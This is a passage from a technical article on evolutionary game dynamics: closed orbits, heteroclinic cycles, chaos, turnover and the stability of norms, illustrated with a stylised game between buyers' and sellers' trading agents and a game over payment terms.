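*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten 1988, reprinted from 1980) reaches the parallel conclusion about invasion by mutants without using an equation of motion.

The University of Helsinki teaching note *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* gives a short proof that mixed strategies cannot resist invasion. Any pure strategy that forms part of a mixed equilibrium earns as much as the mixture. A mutant that always uses this strategy therefore does as well as everyone else, so selection does not remove it.

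A single population may have a further safeguard, because mutants meet each other more often as they become more common and may do badly in those encounters. With separate populations, mutants never meet each other, so at the mixed equilibrium of the checking game, extra trusting agents earn 2, the same as other buyers' agents, however many of them there are. Their numbers affect their payoff only indirectly, by allowing sellers' agents that inflate bills to spread. By the time this makes trusting unprofitable, the sellers' mix has also moved away from equilibrium, and the populations overshoot.

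### Three variants on each side

When each side has two variants and the two sides have opposed interests, the populations typically follow closed orbits around a stable centre. Hofbauer shows that this is not typical of larger games.

With three variants on each side, four numbers describe the state. The usual test of an equilibrium examines very small deviations from it, for which the equations are nearly linear. In a two-population game, reversing the deviations on one side turns a pattern that grows into one that shrinks at the same rate, and vice versa. The equilibrium is therefore unstable unless, in this approximation, no deviation grows or shrinks. In that neutral case, the shares combine two oscillations, usually with different periods.

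With two variants per side, a neutral result means closed orbits, because H exists. With three, it leaves the question open, and the small terms that the linear test ignores decide the outcome. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the squared sizes of the two oscillations. Hofbauer finds that, apart from still smaller terms, they change slowly according to

ρ₁′ = ρ₁(aρ₁ − 2bρ₂)

ρ₂′ = ρ₂(−2aρ₁ + bρ₂),

where a and b depend on the payoffs. For almost all payoffs, neither is zero. If a is positive, the first oscillation grows on its own, and if b is positive, the second one does. If both are negative, each oscillation dies out when it is alone, but the two can still feed each other. When aρ₁ equals bρ₂, for instance, both grow at the same positive rate. The equilibrium is unstable in every case.

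The drift is very slow at first. For a single oscillation with ρ′ = aρ², the time to move away is roughly 1/(aρ) at the starting value of ρ, so halving the initial swing quadruples that time. Hofbauer's simulations confirmed the instability, but only after long runs. Over a limited period, such populations could appear to repeat a fixed cycle while their swings slowly grew.

Rescaled zero-sum games are an exception, because H keeps their paths near the equilibrium. With three variants per side, a game is of this kind only if a single number c satisfies four independent equations. One equation determines c, and the other three hold only if the payoffs match exactly, so a small change to one payoff would usually make at least one of them fail.

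### The Nash–Pareto conjecture

Hofbauer and Sigmund use what they call a Nash–Pareto pair to ask whether rescaled zero-sum games are the only ones with a stable mixed equilibrium. A Nash–Pareto pair is a Nash equilibrium from which the two sides cannot both gain by deviating. Each side's gain is how much more its current mix earns than its equilibrium mix would earn against the same opponents.

In the checking game, the buyers' gain in this sense is (x − 1/2)(3y − 2), and the sellers' gain is always −4/3 times that. At 60 percent trust and 50 percent honesty, for example, the buyers earn 1.7 instead of the 1.75 their equilibrium mix would earn, while the sellers earn 2.2 instead of about 2.13. Both sides can earn more than their equilibrium payoff of 2 at the same time, as they do at full trust and 80 percent honesty. But the sellers' gain is negative there, because they earn 2.4 and their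 equilibrium mix would earn about 2.67.

Hofbauer and Sigmund report a proof that an interior equilibrium is a Nash–Pareto pair exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game, and that every such pair is stable. They conjecture that, conversely, every stable and isolated interior equilibrium is a Nash–Pareto pair, where "isolated" means that no other equilibria are arbitrarily close to it. The conjecture is true with two variants per side, because the equilibrium is then either a saddle or the centre of closed orbits, and closed orbits require opposed interests. Hofbauer's result for three variants supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, since it leaves out exceptional payoffs.

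Hofbauer raised the question in 1996, and it still appears to be open. He also made a related conjecture that when agents switch directly to the best reply instead of copying each other, a unique interior equilibrium can be stable only if the game is zero-sum, up to changes that leave the motion unaffected. According to *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010), that conjecture was also unresolved at the time.

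## Closed orbits, heteroclinic cycles and simple turnover

"Cycling" can refer to several kinds of motion, including the closed orbits of the checking game. The table lists the main ones, along with turnover, which can look like a cycle in a short run of data.

| Motion | What the shares do | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Closed orbit | Return exactly to their start and repeat | Swings of constant size and period. A disturbance changes their size for good. |
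| Limit cycle | Approach one particular closed orbit from any nearby start | Swings that regain their usual size after a disturbance |
| Attracting heteroclinic cycle | Approach a loop of near-uniform states joined by switches | One variant on each side dominates, then another takes over, and the stays get longer |
| Chaos | Never repeat exactly, and tiny differences between starts grow exponentially | Irregular swings that nobody can forecast far ahead |
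| Turnover | Move to new variants for good | A changing leader, but no return of an earlier mix |

Several of these motions can be recurrent, meaning that the path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. A closed orbit does this by repeating exactly, while a chaotic path may do it at irregular intervals.

Limit cycles matter least here, because the two-population dynamics preserve volume in log-odds and so cannot have an attracting limit cycle in the interior. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in a single population, limit cycles are impossible with three types but can occur with four, where simulations also show chaotic attractors. Changes to the equation can also produce limit cycles and chaos. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found both when players sometimes make mistakes in learning. *Coupled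 Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* describes both for agents whose memory of past payoffs fades.

### Rock-paper-scissors in one population

The simplest heteroclinic cycle occurs in a single population whose members play rock-paper-scissors against each other. In an example from Hofbauer and Sigmund, a loss subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, but a win adds only 0.55. Each row shows what one type earns against the others.

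| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 0.55 |
| **Paper** | 0.55 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 0.55 | 0 |

The only equilibrium has one third of each type. In 1980 the mathematician Christopher Zeeman showed that the sign of the table's determinant decides what happens around it. When ties are worth 0, the determinant is the product of the three wins minus the product of the three losses:

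det A = b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃.

Here bᵢ is what the type that beats i gains against it, and aᵢ is what the type that loses to i loses. If the determinant is positive, the equilibrium attracts every population that starts with all three types. If it is zero, the shares of such a population follow closed orbits. If it is negative, the population moves outwards and approaches the loop from rock to paper to scissors and back, unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. In the example the determinant is 0.55³ − 1, or about −0.83, so the negative case applies.

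Each stay near a corner lasts about 1.8 times as long as the one before, because a type's share shrinks faster than it later grows back. When almost everyone plays rock, the average payoff is close to 0. Paper earns 0.55, so its share grows at a rate of 0.55, and scissors earns −1, so its share shrinks at a rate of 1. If the population stays near rock for a time T, the share of scissors falls to roughly e^(−T). Once paper takes over, scissors can invade, but it grows back at a rate of only 0.55, which takes T/0.55, or about 1.8T. A stay of 10 time units is therefore followed by stays of about 18, 33, 60 and 109.

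With unequal payoffs, the stay near type i + 1 lasts aᵢ/bᵢ₊₁ times as long as the stay near type i. Over a full lap, these factors multiply to a₁a₂a₃/(b₁b₂b₃), which exceeds 1 exactly when the determinant is negative. Zeeman's condition is therefore a test of whether each lap takes longer than the last.

In the equation, the losing type becomes rare but never disappears. But a real population is finite, and after a stay of 18 time units the losing type would make up only about one agent in 80 million. If it died out, the cycle would stop unless someone reintroduced that type.

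### Why the averages don't converge

In the checking game, the average shares over one loop equal the equilibrium shares. Near an attracting heteroclinic cycle, the average shares never settle, because the latest stay always makes up a large part of the time elapsed. If each stay is 0.55 times as long as the next, all the earlier stays together last 0.55 + 0.55² + … times as long as the latest, or about 1.22 times. When a stay ends, it therefore accounts for 45 percent of the time since the start, however long the population has been cycling.

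Adding up the stays near each type gives the running averages at that moment:

- 1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55²), or about 54 percent, for the type that has just dominated
- 0.55/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55²), or about 30 percent, for the one before it
- 0.55²/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55²), or about 16 percent, for the one about to take over.

After the next stay the three types exchange places. Each type's average keeps swinging between 16 and 54 percent and never settles at one third. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, gives the general formula and credits Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer with the result that the averages go around a fixed triangle. Observing for longer doesn't make the averages settle, because each swing takes longer than the last.

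The equilibrium payoff is also too low an estimate of how well the population does. At the equilibrium everyone earns −0.15 on average, because a loss subtracts more than a win adds. During a long stay almost every encounter is a tie, so the average payoff is close to 0.

Viossat used the long stays to build a seven-type game in which, from almost every start, all the types in the only equilibrium die out. That equilibrium consists of equal shares of the first three types, which play rock-paper-scissors with losses much larger than wins. A fourth type loses to the first two but beats the third. It does badly against the equilibrium mix, but it spreads during a long stay near the third type. The last three types do very well against the fourth and then cycle among themselves.

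### A long stay can look like a norm

Near the rock corner, almost everyone plays rock for a long time, but this state is not a norm. At a norm, every rare variant loses share. Here, a small group of scissors players shrinks at a rate of 1, but a small group of paper players grows.

Paper, the challenger, takes only about 7.5 time units to rise from 1 percent to half the population, however long the stay lasts. So in a stay of 109 units, its share is below 1 percent for more than nine tenths of the time. Someone who tracked only the common types would see no sign of change during that period, and the state would look more stable the longer it lasted.

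How long a population stays near one state is therefore poor evidence for a stable norm. It would be better to measure whether any rare variant is growing, or to introduce each known alternative in small numbers and see whether it spreads.

### The loop in the checking game

With one population per side, a near-uniform state is a pair of variants, one from each side. The checking game has a loop through its four pairs that follows the arrows of its preference graph. At each pair, one rare variant grows and the other shrinks, each at a rate equal to the payoff gap between it and the common variant on its side.

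| Combination | Rare variant that grows | Rare variant that shrinks | Relative length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, honest | Inflating, at 2 | Checking, at 1 | 2 |
| Trust, inflate | Checking, at 2 | Honest, at 2 | 1 |
| Check, inflate | Honest, at 2 | Trusting, at 2 | 1 |
| Check, honest | Trusting, at 1 | Inflating, at 2 | 2 |

The variant that shrinks during one stay invades during the next, so the calculation works as in rock-paper-scissors. The four shrinking rates multiply to 8, and so do the four growth rates. Although the loop exists, it therefore doesn't attract nearby orbits, and each lap close to it takes exactly as long as the lap before.

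This holds for every cyclic game with two variants on each side, because each payoff gap counts once as a shrinking rate and once as a growth rate. For example, trusting earns 1 more than checking against honest sellers, so checking shrinks at a rate of 1 when most buyers' agents trust, and trusting grows at a rate of 1 when most of them check.

The widest closed orbits of the checking game look much like a heteroclinic cycle, with long stays near one state and fast switches to the next. Trust and honesty dominate together for a third of each lap, and in a short record this could easily be mistaken for a norm. One would have to compare several laps to see that the stays are not getting longer.

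### Two populations with three variants each

With three variants on each side, the loop can attract nearby trajectories. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied rock-paper-scissors between two players who each adjust how often they choose each move. The model uses the replicator equations for two populations. A win gives a player 1 and a loss gives −1, while a tie gives one player εx and the other εy, both between −1 and 1. As an example, they suggest two broadcasters choosing between sport, news and drama for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, and if both choose the same category, it may prefer one company's programme.

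There are nine pairs of pure variants, and each is a rest point that populations can approach and leave again. The paths between them form a heteroclinic network, which contains several loops with corners in common. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016), in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game*, worked out which of five simple loops attract:

- In the win–loss loop, the side that is losing always switches to the move that beats its opponent. If εx + εy is negative, this loop attracts almost all nearby paths. If the sum is positive, almost no path stays near it.
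- In two loops, one side never wins and switches only from losing to a tie. They attract some nearby paths, but only if the sum is positive and that side's payoff for a tie is high enough.
- In the other two loops, one side moves from a loss to a tie and then to a win before the other side reacts. These loops never attract.

Peixe and Rodrigues (2022) explain in *Stability of Heteroclinic Cycles* that no loop in a network can attract every nearby path, because some paths near a shared corner leave along a different loop. They studied a game among three groups with two variants each, in which the network contains six loops. They found that when the network as a whole attracts nearby paths and one of its loops also attracts, almost no paths stay near the other loops.

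The attraction can be very weak. In one simulation, Sato and colleagues set εx = −0.1 and εy = 0.05. With these values, Garrido-da-Silva and Castro's formulas imply that each lap of the win–loss loop eventually takes only about 6 percent longer than the one before. If both tie payoffs were −0.5, each lap would take more than three times as long as the last. If the two tie payoffs summed to zero, the laps would not lengthen at all, as in the checking game.

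Stays that grow by a fixed factor grow in proportion to the time elapsed. In the single-population example, the latest stay always makes up 45 percent of the total. It is therefore misleading for Sato and colleagues to describe the stays as growing linearly with time, in contrast to exponential growth in a single population. The two cases differ in the size of the factor.

They also ran a case where εx + εy is positive, with εx = 0.1 and εy = −0.05. The populations again approached the edge and the stays grew longer on average, but their lengths varied irregularly. This fits Garrido-da-Silva and Castro's conditions, under which none of the five loops is attracting at these values. An observer would see long periods of uniformity but couldn't predict when the next one would end.

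### When recurrence is guaranteed

If the tie payoffs add up to zero, the game is zero-sum and has an interior equilibrium. Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem then applies: if a motion preserves volume and every path stays within bounds, almost all paths return arbitrarily close to their starting points infinitely often.

The idea of the proof is to follow a small patch of starting points in a region a hundred times its volume, and record where the patch is after each time unit. These copies all have the same volume, so at most a hundred fit into the region without overlapping, and eventually two must overlap. If we run both back in time until the earlier one is at its starting position, the later one still overlaps with it, so some of the starting points have returned to the patch.

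The replicator equation preserves volume when written in log-odds, and the constant H keeps the paths bounded. The theorem does not cover the terms game, because its log-odds grow without limit.

Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove recurrence for any number of populations whose pairwise games are zero-sum, if an interior equilibrium exists. Their theorem also allows zero-sum games within a population. They show that without an interior equilibrium, a single population playing a zero-sum game loses every type that no equilibrium uses, and they cite a corresponding result for two players, in which play converges to the boundary.

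The starting shares can then determine whether the surviving types settle at fixed shares or keep cycling. Boone and Piliouras add a useless fourth move, fork, to ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Fork loses 10 to each of the other moves and dies out. If each type starts with a quarter of the population, rock, paper and scissors stay equally common and settle at one third each. If rock instead starts with 3/16 and paper with 5/16, the three surviving types end up on a closed orbit.

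Legacci and colleagues extend recurrence to every harmonic game, with any number of players and for a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. They also show that in harmonic games with equal weights, the paths repeat exactly if the game is small enough. This covers two players with two variants each, two players with two and three variants respectively, and three players with two variants each.

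These theorems do not give the time a return takes. With ten variants on each side, 18 numbers describe the state, and all of them must return close to their earlier values at the same time. That could take far longer than any product stays on the market. Recurrence shows that the shares don't converge, but in a large game it does not imply that anyone would observe a cycle.

The zero-sum condition must also hold exactly. When the two tie payoffs add up to −0.05, the populations approach the edge instead of recurring. Each lap is then only about 6 percent longer than the last, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart with data from two or three laps.

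### Chaos in a children's game

Recurrent paths can still be chaotic. Sato and colleagues simulated the zero-sum case, in which one side gains ε from every tie and the other loses it. With ε = 0, every path they computed was a regular combination of oscillations. With ε = 0.25, some paths became chaotic while others nearby stayed regular. In one series of runs at this value, the first player started with rock half the time. Paths that started with 1, 2 or 3 percent paper were chaotic, and those with 4 or 5 percent were not. With ε = 0.5, the path that started with 4 percent paper became chaotic too.

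Small differences grew moderately fast. In the most chaotic run, they doubled about every 11 time units on average. If a time unit were a month, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the measured shares would grow to more than 3 points in about five years, provided it grew at that rate throughout.

Chaos makes individual paths unpredictable, but some overall regularities remain. Sato and colleagues note that long-run average payoffs still equal those at the equilibrium, although payoffs at any one time vary more. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) repeated the runs with ε = 0.25 to test a method for recovering a game's dynamics from data. The recovered system's paths had almost the same cross-sections as the true system's.

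Sato and colleagues also argue that chaos could last where regular cycles would not, because an opponent can extrapolate a regular pattern and profit from it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, since neither lets an opponent gain from a forecast. In the checking game, a seller's developer who recognised the closed orbit could prepare for the next rise in trust. The replicator equation can't represent such planning because it depends only on current payoffs.

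More participants make chaos more likely. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) found chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with ties worth nothing, when three populations all played each other, but none when only two populations played. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied a related learning rule in random games with many possible actions. They found fixed points, limit cycles and chaos. The range of settings in which learning settled on one stable point shrank towards zero as the number of players grew.

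### Cycling and turnover

In all the cycles above, the population returns, at least approximately, to an earlier composition. A change of leader does not show that this has happened.

Suppose that the most widely used selling agent changes every quarter, but no old behaviour ever returns. The replicator equation can produce this without any conflict. Let the sellers' developer have a long series of variants, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which earns 1 more than the one before it, whatever the buyers' agents do. All of them are present from the start, with shares proportional to e^(−1.5k²) for variant k, so the later ones are extremely rare. After t months, the share of variant k is proportional to

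e^(kt − 1.5k²).

This is largest for the variant whose number is closest to t/3, so the lead passes to the next variant every three months. A typical variant peaks at about 69 percent of all use of the sellers' agents. Its share falls to 15 percent three months later and 0.2 percent three months after that, and it never recovers.

Over three quarters, this market would resemble one lap of rock-paper-scissors, with three successive leaders. In the fourth quarter, a cyclic market would return to its first leader, but here a fourth variant takes over. The buyers' agents have no influence on the sequence, so the two sides have no opposed interests. The preference graph has no loop either, because every arrow on the sellers' side leads to a higher-numbered variant. If the series ended, the last variant would take over for good. The lead would keep changing only if the developer kept releasing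 better variants, because the equation only redistributes share among variants that already exist.

Reintroducing an old variant in small numbers would distinguish cycling from simple turnover even before a full cycle had passed. In rock-paper-scissors, rock gains share again when scissors dominates. In the market with turnover, variant 1 would lose share as quickly as before if someone reintroduced it while variant 4 was in the lead.

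Both tests must compare behaviour rather than product names. If a developer replaces an agent that inflates bills with an honest one under a new name, the market may have returned to an earlier mix of honest and bill-inflating agents. An update can also change how an agent bills without changing its name.

The result can also depend on how finely an observer distinguishes behaviours. Suppose sellers' agents keep finding new ways to inflate bills, and buyers' agents keep learning to detect them. The shares of honest and inflated bills could then rise and fall in a cycle, even if no trick ever returned. Anyone who claims such a market cycles has to say which behaviours count as the same, ideally before looking at the data.

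## When incompatible payoffs still produce a stable norm

The argument for cycling fails wherever a pair of variants is a strict equilibrium, because that pair attracts nearby populations. The terms game has two such pairs, even though the developers disagree about which is better. The checking game has none, but some changes to its payoffs or the addition of one new variant would create such a pair.

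### Norms and conventions

A norm in the sense used here is just a strict equilibrium that the populations have reached. It needn't be fair, and nobody has to feel bound by it. Philosophers usually ask more of a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the most influential account, which David Lewis published in 1969. For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if:

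- everyone follows it and expects everyone else to
- everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions
- everyone wants the last person to conform if all the others do
- a different regularity could have taken its place on the same terms.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Both norms of the terms game come close to this. When nearly all agents propose P, each developer loses if the other's agents deviate, and Q would have been a workable alternative. The developers' preferences differ, but coordination problems can include some conflict. In the encyclopedia's example, a phone call drops and each person would rather the other called back. The payoffs for a successful call are 2 and 1, as in the terms game.

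Agents may well lack common knowledge, but *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) shows that a group can learn to coordinate without it if its members usually choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others did in the past.

Other norms are further from Lewis's idea. If a marketplace fines inflated bills heavily enough, trust and honesty form a norm in the checking game, but no other norm could replace it. Honest sellers also earn 2 whether buyers trust or check, so they have no reason to prefer being trusted. The economist Robert Sugden's account fits this case better, because it treats conventions as behaviours that resist invasion by deviants. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that sending thank-you notes can remain a convention after most people have stopped, but it would then not be a norm in the sense used here.

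### How the terms game settles

Let x be the share of A's agents that propose P and y the share of B's agents that do. The replicator equation gives

x′ = x(1 − x)(3y − 1)

y′ = y(1 − y)(3x − 2).

The mixed equilibrium at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3 is a saddle, so almost every path ends at one of the norms. On the line x + y = 1, substituting y = 1 − x gives y′ = −x′, so the sum stays at 1 and no path can cross the line. Populations that start above it end at P, and those that start below it end at Q.

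The set of starting states that lead to a norm is its basin of attraction. Here each norm's basin is half of all possible states, and a small difference near the line between the basins decides the outcome. If half of B's agents propose P at the start, P wins when 51 percent of A's agents also propose it, and Q wins when only 49 percent do.

Populations that start exactly on the line approach the mixed equilibrium, where agents agree on terms in four ninths of their encounters. Each side then earns 2/3 on average, less than the 1 that even the less favoured side earns under a norm.

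### Relative speed and the Red King effect

So far, both populations have responded equally fast to payoff differences. Suppose that use moves between B's variants twice as fast for the same payoff advantage:

y′ = 2y(1 − y)(3x − 2).

If half of each developer's agents propose P at the start, equal speeds would put the two populations on the dividing line. With the unequal speeds here, the share of B's agents proposing P falls at a rate of 0.25, while A's share rises at only 0.125. Once fewer than a third of B's agents propose P, A's agents do better proposing Q. About 55 percent of A's agents propose P at that point, but that share then shrinks, and both populations end at Q, the terms B prefers.

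The extra speed doesn't move the norms or the mixed equilibrium, but it bends the dividing line, so Q's basin grows from 50 to about 54 percent of all starting states. If B were arbitrarily fast, Q's basin would cover two thirds of them. *From friend to foe and back* models species whose relationship can shift between mutual benefit and exploitation, and there too relative speed moves the boundary between basins but not the rest points.

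In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that when a partnership benefits both species, the slower-evolving one is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name plays on the "Red Queen" theory, which holds that coevolution favours fast evolution.

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes Bergstrom and Lachmann's game. In the version below, each side either insists, by proposing the terms it likes best, or gives way, by proposing the terms the other side likes best.

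| | B insists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A gives way** | 1, 2 | k, k |

k is at least 0 and less than 2. It is 0 in the terms game, because two agents that each propose the other's favourite terms don't match, and it would be 1.5 if they split the difference instead. The slower side's preferred norm has the larger basin if k is above 1, and the faster side's if k is below 1.

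The reason is that insisting pays only if the share of the other side's agents that insist is below

(2 − k)/(3 − k).

If both populations are below this threshold, insisting has the higher payoff on both sides, and the faster side commits to its own terms first. If both are above it, giving way has the higher payoff, so the faster side gives way first and the slower one gets the terms it wants. The threshold is 2/3 for k = 0, 1/2 for k = 1 and 1/3 for k = 1.5, so a higher k leaves more starting states in which speed is a handicap. The game with k = 1.5 is a mirror image of the terms game, so a side that is twice as fast gets its terms from only about 46 percent of starting states.

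Adapting faster can also be a handicap in the terms game. If 80 percent of each developer's agents insist at the start, B's agents give way faster than A's, and the populations end at P. Two developers that each launched with their own terms as the default would be in this position.

The value k = 1 is also the cutoff for Lewis's definition of a convention. At a norm, the side that gives way earns 1, and it would earn k if the other side gave way too. When k is above 1, it would therefore prefer the other side to break the norm, so Lewis would not count the norm as a convention. These are exactly the games in which the slower side has the advantage.

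Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, find that the advantage can also shift between the faster and slower partners if they reward each other, if their payoffs are unequal or if the numbers of cooperative partners differ.

When the two sides' interests are opposed, their relative speed doesn't affect average payoffs in the replicator equation. In the checking game, each side averages 2 over a loop at any speed. But Veller and colleagues find that in finite populations where new mutants keep appearing, the faster side does better because it escapes unfavourable pairings sooner.

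### Which norm lasts under repeated shocks

Under the replicator equation, populations never leave a norm. But real agents sometimes make mistakes or try something new, and if enough do so at once, the populations can move to a different norm. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) shows that ongoing mutations greatly reduce the number of equilibria that matter in the long run. Young (1993) similarly shows that when mistakes are very rare, a population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time, and that equilibrium is called stochastically stable.

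In *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996), several classes must agree on rules before they can deal with each other, much as in the terms game. In each period, people from different classes meet and each names a set of rules. Most repeat their last choice or choose the best reply to the other classes' choices in the previous period, and a few choose at random.

Suppose A's and B's agents behave like this and are at P. If a third of A's agents mistakenly propose Q, P and Q are equally good for B's agents, because 1 × 2/3 = 2 × 1/3. If more than a third do, B's agents prefer Q. A's agents would prefer Q only if more than two thirds of B's proposed it. The easiest way out of P is therefore for a third of A's agents to make this mistake at the same time. The easiest way out of Q is for a third of B's agents to mistakenly propose P, so the two norms are equally stable. In general,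 with two sets of terms and no payoff for a mismatch, the stable terms are those with the larger product of payoffs. Here both products are 2.

A compromise can break the tie. Let R be payment half in advance and half on delivery, worth 1.5 to each side. If both sides are at P, 40 percent of A's agents must choose R by mistake before R becomes attractive to B's agents. Moving back from R to P is slightly harder, because about 43 percent of B's agents must choose P by mistake. Across all the routes between the three norms, R is the stable one. It would still be stable if it were worth only 1.42 to each side, even though the two sides would then earn less in total than at P or Q.

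In Young's example of property in marriage, sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the spouse, while joint ownership is worth 3 to each. Joint ownership is stable, and remains so as long as it is worth more than √5, or about 2.24, to each. Young also proves a general result that stable norms are efficient and give the worst-off class a share close to the largest that any norm could give it. Norms that leave a group very dissatisfied are easier to overturn because that group needs little encouragement to try something else.

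Two developers could also earn 1.5 each on average without a third set of terms. For example, their agents could propose P when an order number is even and Q when it is odd. Neither side would gain by ignoring the number, because an agent that always proposed its favourite terms would match the other agent only half the time and earn 1 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf treat conventions as equilibria of this kind.

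The figure of one third depends on agents choosing best replies. Under the replicator equation, P would survive such a mistake. Hardly any of B's agents propose Q at the start, so Q would take a long time to spread among them, and A's agents would return to P in the meantime.

Copying also changes the long-run effect of speed. In Veller and colleagues' model, agents in finite populations reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and mutants occasionally appear. When k is small, a norm usually ends because the less favoured side begins to insist, even though this lowers its payoff, and the behaviour takes over by chance. This is more likely in small populations or under weak selection, where payoffs have little influence on reproduction. The side with the smaller population or weaker selection therefore spends more time at its preferred norm in the long run, although the opposite holds in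 the short run. With 100 agents per side and k = 0.8, making selection about 7 percent stronger on one side reduces the ratio of time at that side's preferred norm to time at the other norm by 30 percent. Differences in generation time and mutation rate have no long-run effect if the populations are otherwise alike.

The long-run outcome may take too long to arrive to matter. Suppose that each side has 30 agents and that each agent proposes the wrong terms by mistake 1 percent of the time. The chance that ten or more of A's agents do so in the same round is about one in four trillion. Veller and colleagues likewise find that the waiting time grows exponentially with population size when selection is strong. Large populations would then stay at whichever norm they reached first.

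Young notes that the conclusions still hold if mistakes come in groups, provided each group is a small fraction of the population. This condition may not hold for AI agents, because a single update can change the behaviour of many agents at once. Updating a third of A's agents would be as disruptive as ten simultaneous mistakes among 30 agents.

### Turning the checking game into a game with a norm

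The checking game cycles because honest sellers' agents earn 2 from trusting buyers while inflating agents earn 4. One remedy is a bonus b for both sides whenever a trusting buyer meets an honest seller, such as a discount on the marketplace's fees:

| | Seller honest | Seller inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer trusts** | 3 + b, 2 + b | 0, 4 |
| **Buyer checks** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

If b is above 2, honesty is better for sellers whatever buyers do. Trust is the buyer's best reply to honesty, so the two form a strict equilibrium. Inflating dies out, and every population that starts with all four variants reaches the norm.

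A smaller bonus makes matters worse in one respect. For b below 2, the populations still cycle, around the equilibrium at

x = 2/(4 − b) and y = 2/(3 + b),

where x is now the trusting share of buyers' agents and y is the honest share of sellers' agents. Without a bonus, half the buyers' agents trust and two thirds of the sellers' agents are honest on average. With a bonus of 1, two thirds trust and only half are honest. The bonus makes trust more attractive to buyers, so they tolerate more inflated bills before they start to check. If only sellers received it, average honesty would remain at two thirds. The sellers' part is also the one that creates the norm, because only sellers have a reason to leave the pair of trust and honesty.

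A new variant can have the same effect without changing the existing payoffs. Suppose the sellers' developer introduces agents with verifiable terms, whose bills include a record that the buyer's system can confirm automatically. Trusting buyers pay these bills at once and place larger orders, while buyers who insist on a separate check cause costly delays. A buyer gets 3 for trusting such an agent and 2 for checking it. The table shows what the seller gets, with two possible payoffs for the new variant.

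| Seller's variant | Against trust | Against checking | Average over the old cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inflates | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Verifiable, smaller orders | 3.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Verifiable, larger orders | 4.5 | 1 | 2.75 |

On average over the old cycle, half the buyers' agents trust, so the new variant earns more than the other sellers' agents in both cases. It therefore spreads when it is rare, but this doesn't guarantee a norm.

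With the smaller orders, sellers still earn more from trusting buyers by inflating bills (4) than by offering verifiable terms (3.5). The populations can then cycle between inflated and verifiable bills. On average over this cycle, two thirds of the buyers' agents trust and the sellers earn about 2.67. Ordinary honest agents earn only 2, so they die out while the cycling continues.

With the larger orders, agents that offer verifiable terms earn more than inflating agents whether buyers' agents trust or check, so inflating agents disappear. Checking then earns less than trusting, so trust spreads. Once more than about 29 percent of buyers' agents trust, offering verifiable terms also earns more than ordinary honesty. Trusting and offering verifiable terms become a norm, and the populations reach it from any starting mix that includes all the variants.

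### Finding norms with the preference graph

The same test works for tables of any size. It consists of drawing the preference graph and looking for sink components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach each other along the arrows, with no arrows leading out of the group. A sink component with a single node is a strict equilibrium and so a possible norm. If a sink component has several nodes and there are no ties in payoffs, then at every node in it at least one side can gain by changing.

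| Game | Sink components | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Checking game | All four pairs together | Cycling |
| With a heavy fine for inflating | Trust and honest | Norm |
| With a bonus below 2 | All four pairs together | Cycling |
| With a bonus above 2 | Trust and honest | Norm |
| With verifiable terms, smaller orders | All six pairs together | Cycling |
| With verifiable terms, larger orders | Trust and verifiable | Norm |
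| Terms game | P with P; Q with Q | One of two norms |
| Terms game with compromise R | P with P; Q with Q; R with R | One of three norms |
| Rock-paper-scissors between two populations | All nine pairs together | Cycling |

Every game has at least one sink component, and a computer can find them quickly. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) notes that games with two variants on each side and no ties have only four different graphs. One is the square cycle of the checking game, another has the two sinks of the terms game, and the other two have a single sink each. These two differ in whether one side or both have a variant that is always better.

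The graph shows the direction of each preference but not its strength, so it doesn't show which norm has the larger basin of attraction or which would survive repeated shocks. It also can't distinguish between kinds of cycling. Rock-paper-scissors has the same graph for every tie payoff between −1 and 1, but its paths may recur, become chaotic or approach a heteroclinic cycle.

If two honest selling agents differ only in writing style, their payoffs tie, so arrows run both ways between them and a sink component may contain both. This is still a norm of honest billing if we count the two variants as one behaviour.

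### What the graph guarantees

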